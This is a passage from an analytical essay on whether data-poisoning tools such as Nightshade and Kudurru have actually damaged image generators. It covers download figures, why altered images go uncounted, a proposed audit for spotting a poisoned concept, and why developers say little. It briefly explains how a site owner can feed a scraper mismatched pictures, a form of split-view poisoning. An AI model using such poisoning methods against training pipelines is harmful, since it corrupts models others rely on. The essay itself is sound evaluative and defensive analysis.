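The closest thing to real-world poisoning may be Kudurru, a program from the startup Spawning that detects attempts to download large numbers of images from a website. The site's owner can then block the scraper or send it pictures that don't match what it requested. More than a thousand websites had joined, according to TRT World's *Artists employ tech weapons against AI copycats*. If the scraper is using an old list of image addresses and captions, sending the wrong pictures amounts to split-view poisoning by the site's legitimate owner, who doesn't need to buy an expired domain. But the article doesn't report how many owners sent false pictures or mention any damaged model. Writing new captions for the downloaded pictures would also undo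 this kind of poisoning.

### What developers have said

Developers have said very little about poisoning. Soon after Nightshade's release, Ben Zhao told VentureBeat that he hadn't heard from the companies behind DALL·E 3, Midjourney or Stable Diffusion, and didn't expect to. Microsoft declined to comment for the article *Data poisoning anti-AI theft tools emerge*, and OpenAI and IBM didn't respond to requests for comment.

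MIT Technology Review later contacted the makers of all three generators, and only OpenAI replied. Its spokesperson said that the company was always looking for ways to make its systems "more robust against this type of abuse", but didn't say whether poisoning had ever affected one. A company has reason to prepare for an attack even if it has never succeeded, so the reply doesn't show that Glaze and Nightshade work, although 80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"* takes the word "abuse" as a sign that they do. The article correctly points out that only the developers could give a definitive answer.

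### Nearly nine million downloads

People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the five days after its release in January 2024. The two Chicago tools, Glaze and Nightshade, had almost nine million downloads between them by June 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025). Press reports still gave the same figure in April 2026, so the figure can't show whether use had grown since June 2025.

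Most of those downloads were of Glaze, which isn't meant to damage base models. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) reported more than five million downloads of Glaze and more than two million of Nightshade. University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* gives a figure of almost seven million for Glaze alone, so Nightshade probably accounts for about two million of the nine million.

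Nightshade has fewer users than downloads, because one person may download it several times. The University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* (2024) announced version 1.0.2 less than three months after the first release, and its fix for Mac users gave them a reason to download the program again.

A user may also post few altered pictures. Mignon Zakuga told Scientific American that treating a single image can take hours. At two hours each, 500 pictures would take a computer six weeks. The download page also advised artists whose style might be mimicked not to post pictures treated only with Nightshade. Many artists decided to run both Nightshade and Glaze, one after the other, but Zhao told VentureBeat that his team hadn't fully tested how the two work together. The pictures artists post may therefore be weaker or stronger poison than the ones in the Nightshade paper.

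Even many posted pictures may be spread over too many subjects. Suppose that the two million downloads represent 500,000 active users who each post ten altered pictures, or five million in total. If 2 percent of them reach a developer's training set, as in the earlier example, it receives 100,000. Spread evenly over 1,000 concepts, that is 100 per concept, while the estimate for "alien" in a set of 600 million images was 1,440. All of these inputs except the download count are guesses. The pictures would also have their full effect only if those for each concept pushed it toward the same destination. But illustrators who use Nightshade probably draw some subjects, such as dragons, much more often than others, so a few concepts could receive far more than 100.

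### Nobody has counted the altered images

A count of altered images in a real training set would make most of these guesses unnecessary, but nobody seems to have published one. Carlini and colleagues searched for signs of split-view poisoning by checking who owned the domains, but they did this before Nightshade existed. LAION's large lists also predate Nightshade, so a Nightshade image can be at one of their addresses only if somebody replaced the original file later.

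Researchers could run a detector such as LightShed on a fresh sample of web images, but the altered pictures are probably very rare. If one picture in 100,000 carries Nightshade's perturbation, a sample of a million contains about ten. A detector that wrongly flags 0.03 percent of clean pictures would add about 300 false alarms, and people can't easily tell these from the altered pictures by eye.

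Artists could help count the altered pictures in a training dataset, since they know which of their own they altered. Spawning runs a website, haveibeentrained.com, where people can search for their work in training data. If a dataset collected after January 2024 could be searched this way, artists could look for their altered pictures and report how many they found. The total would be a minimum, but it would include no false matches.

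### An egg instead of a red balloon

In *Data poisoning* (December 2023), Thomson and Angus asked readers to imagine requesting a red balloon against a blue sky and getting an egg, then a watermelon on the second attempt. They wrote that the generator "may have been" poisoned, but they offered this as an illustration and didn't claim that it had happened. The Tom's Guide article *Artists turn AI against itself with tools designed to protect their work* retold the example and called such a picture "evidence" that someone had poisoned the generator's dataset.

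It is very weak evidence. Generators often draw the wrong thing without any help from an attacker. Thomson and Angus themselves list badly drawn hands as a possible symptom, and note that earlier models had trouble with hands anyway. How much one wrong picture should change our minds depends on how much more often a poisoned model would produce it:

$$\frac{P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{wrong})}=\frac{P(\text{poisoned})}{P(\text{clean})}\times\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{poisoned})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{clean})}$$

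Suppose a poisoned model gets balloons wrong 90 percent of the time and a clean one 8 percent of the time. One wrong picture then multiplies the odds that the model is poisoned by about 11. If we had put the chance at one in 10,000, we should now put it at about one in 900.

The wrong pictures that become public are also a biased sample. If 1,000 people ask a clean model for a red balloon, about 80 will get something else at that error rate, and only those 80 will have a strange picture to share.

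The watermelon makes this story fit a single Nightshade attack less well, because such an attack pushes a concept toward only one other. Several artists who poisoned "balloon" in different directions could have caused an egg followed by a watermelon, but ordinary error seems more likely.

### A better test

A tester would start with a concept that people suspect has been poisoned, such as "balloon", and write a fixed set of prompts covering it, related words such as "airship" and "kite", and unrelated ones such as "bridge". Thomson and Angus propose a similar audit for developers, using a small, carefully labelled set of examples kept out of training.

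The tester then runs every prompt many times on the new and previous versions of the generator. If the old version gets 8 of 100 balloons wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong, the gap is far too large to be chance, provided the tester chose "balloon" in advance. A tester who compares 1,000 concepts will find some that appear worse by chance, and has to retest those with newly generated pictures.

A decline still doesn't establish poisoning, because the developer may have changed its captioner or filtered out too many balloon pictures. The next step is to check what the 40 wrong pictures show. If 35 of them show eggs, an ordinary loss of quality is a poor explanation. Damage that is worst for "balloon", milder for "airship" and absent for "bridge" would also fit the pattern Nightshade produced in the laboratory.

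This test can miss real poisoning. Attacks that aim for many different wrong objects would not produce a single consistent one, and the test prompts might not reveal a subtle bias or include a rare trigger. The test can also raise a false alarm, because a batch of files that the developer mislabelled by accident could turn balloons into eggs just as consistently. To tell an accident from an attack, someone has to find the responsible images and trace where they came from. The strongest proof would be to retrain the model without those images and find that it draws balloons again.

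| Step | Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 | Stable Diffusion XL | Midjourney, ChatGPT Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with an earlier version | Yes | Yes | Only while the company offers it |
| Measure which words the model treats as related | Yes | Yes | No, only estimate with another model |
| Search the training images | Largely | No | No |
| Retrain without the suspect images | Yes, at great cost | No | No |

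An outsider can therefore collect suspicious results from a closed model but can't prove that a poisoned image caused them. For DALL·E 3, even the comparison is no longer possible through OpenAI's own products, because the company has withdrawn the model. The full test works best on early versions of Stable Diffusion, but these came out before Nightshade, so testing them can't show whether artists' use of the tool has had an effect.

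### Why is there no known case?

One explanation is that poisoning fails in practice. There may be too few poisoned pictures, or they may be spread over too many concepts. Websites may weaken the perturbations by recompressing the pictures, and any that remain may not affect an encoder they weren't designed for. Experiments have already shown or suggested each of these weaknesses.

Another possibility is that poisoned images do get into the training data, but developers find them before release and keep quiet. If a developer announced the discovery, attackers would learn which methods came close to working, and the company would confirm that it had collected work by artists who objected. Chicago magazine reports that the illustrators' lawsuit names Midjourney as well as Stability AI, so both companies have a legal reason to be careful about what they say about their training data.

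The silence doesn't help us choose between the two, because a company that had never seen any poison would also have nothing to announce. The two also overlap, because a developer's routine data cleaning may remove some poison unnoticed, and its staff could then honestly say that they had never had a poisoning problem.

For common concepts, failure in practice seems the more likely explanation, because an attack on "dog" would need a huge supply of pictures, and millions of users would be unlikely to overlook a successful one. The missing evidence is a much weaker sign of failure for a minor cartoon character or a little-known illustrator. A few dozen altered pictures might be enough, few people would ever type the name, and those who did might assume that the model had never learned it.

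A company's internal records could settle more than further outside tests. If the developers disclosed their filtering logs in the lawsuit, for instance, the logs might show whether anyone had found Nightshade pictures and what happened to them.

### Success without a poisoned model

The Nightshade team wants to make licensed pictures a realistic alternative to scraped ones, and it can achieve this without breaking a generator. The tool also succeeds if developers avoid artists' pictures because some might be poisoned. A user of the finished generator couldn't tell whether the tool had deterred developers or failed completely, since the model would draw dogs correctly in both cases.

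There is little evidence that Nightshade has made developers scrape less or license more, and no developer seems to have said that it did. Zhao said that several companies had asked to use the tool, according to an AFP report carried by TRT World. That shows interest among owners of pictures, who already opposed scraping, but not a change among developers.

Developers have made concessions to artists, but these have explanations other than poisoning. Stability AI (2023) told a US House hearing in May of that year that its training datasets respected robots.txt and that upcoming versions of Stable Diffusion would honour artists' opt-out requests. The Nightshade paper appeared months later. In 2025, OpenAI announced that it would block some requests for pictures in the style of living artists. According to the University of Cambridge, this followed a public debate about copyright, set off by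 a wave of pictures imitating the animation company Studio Ghibli.

Over the same period, Reddit, Stack Overflow and Twitter were becoming more explicit that they would sue developers who used their content without permission, according to an interviewee in *Data poisoning anti-AI theft tools emerge*. A lawsuit can cost a developer far more than a detector for Nightshade, so if scraping did decline, the threat of lawsuits would be a more obvious cause than poisoning.

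Comparing similar art websites could help show whether Nightshade itself deters scraping. If OpenAI's crawler began to avoid sites where many artists use the tool but kept visiting sites where few do, that would be some evidence of deterrence. Site owners could check this in their server logs, as long as both groups of sites had the same robots.txt rules and legal terms. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and it wouldn't work for Midjourney, whose crawler has no public name.
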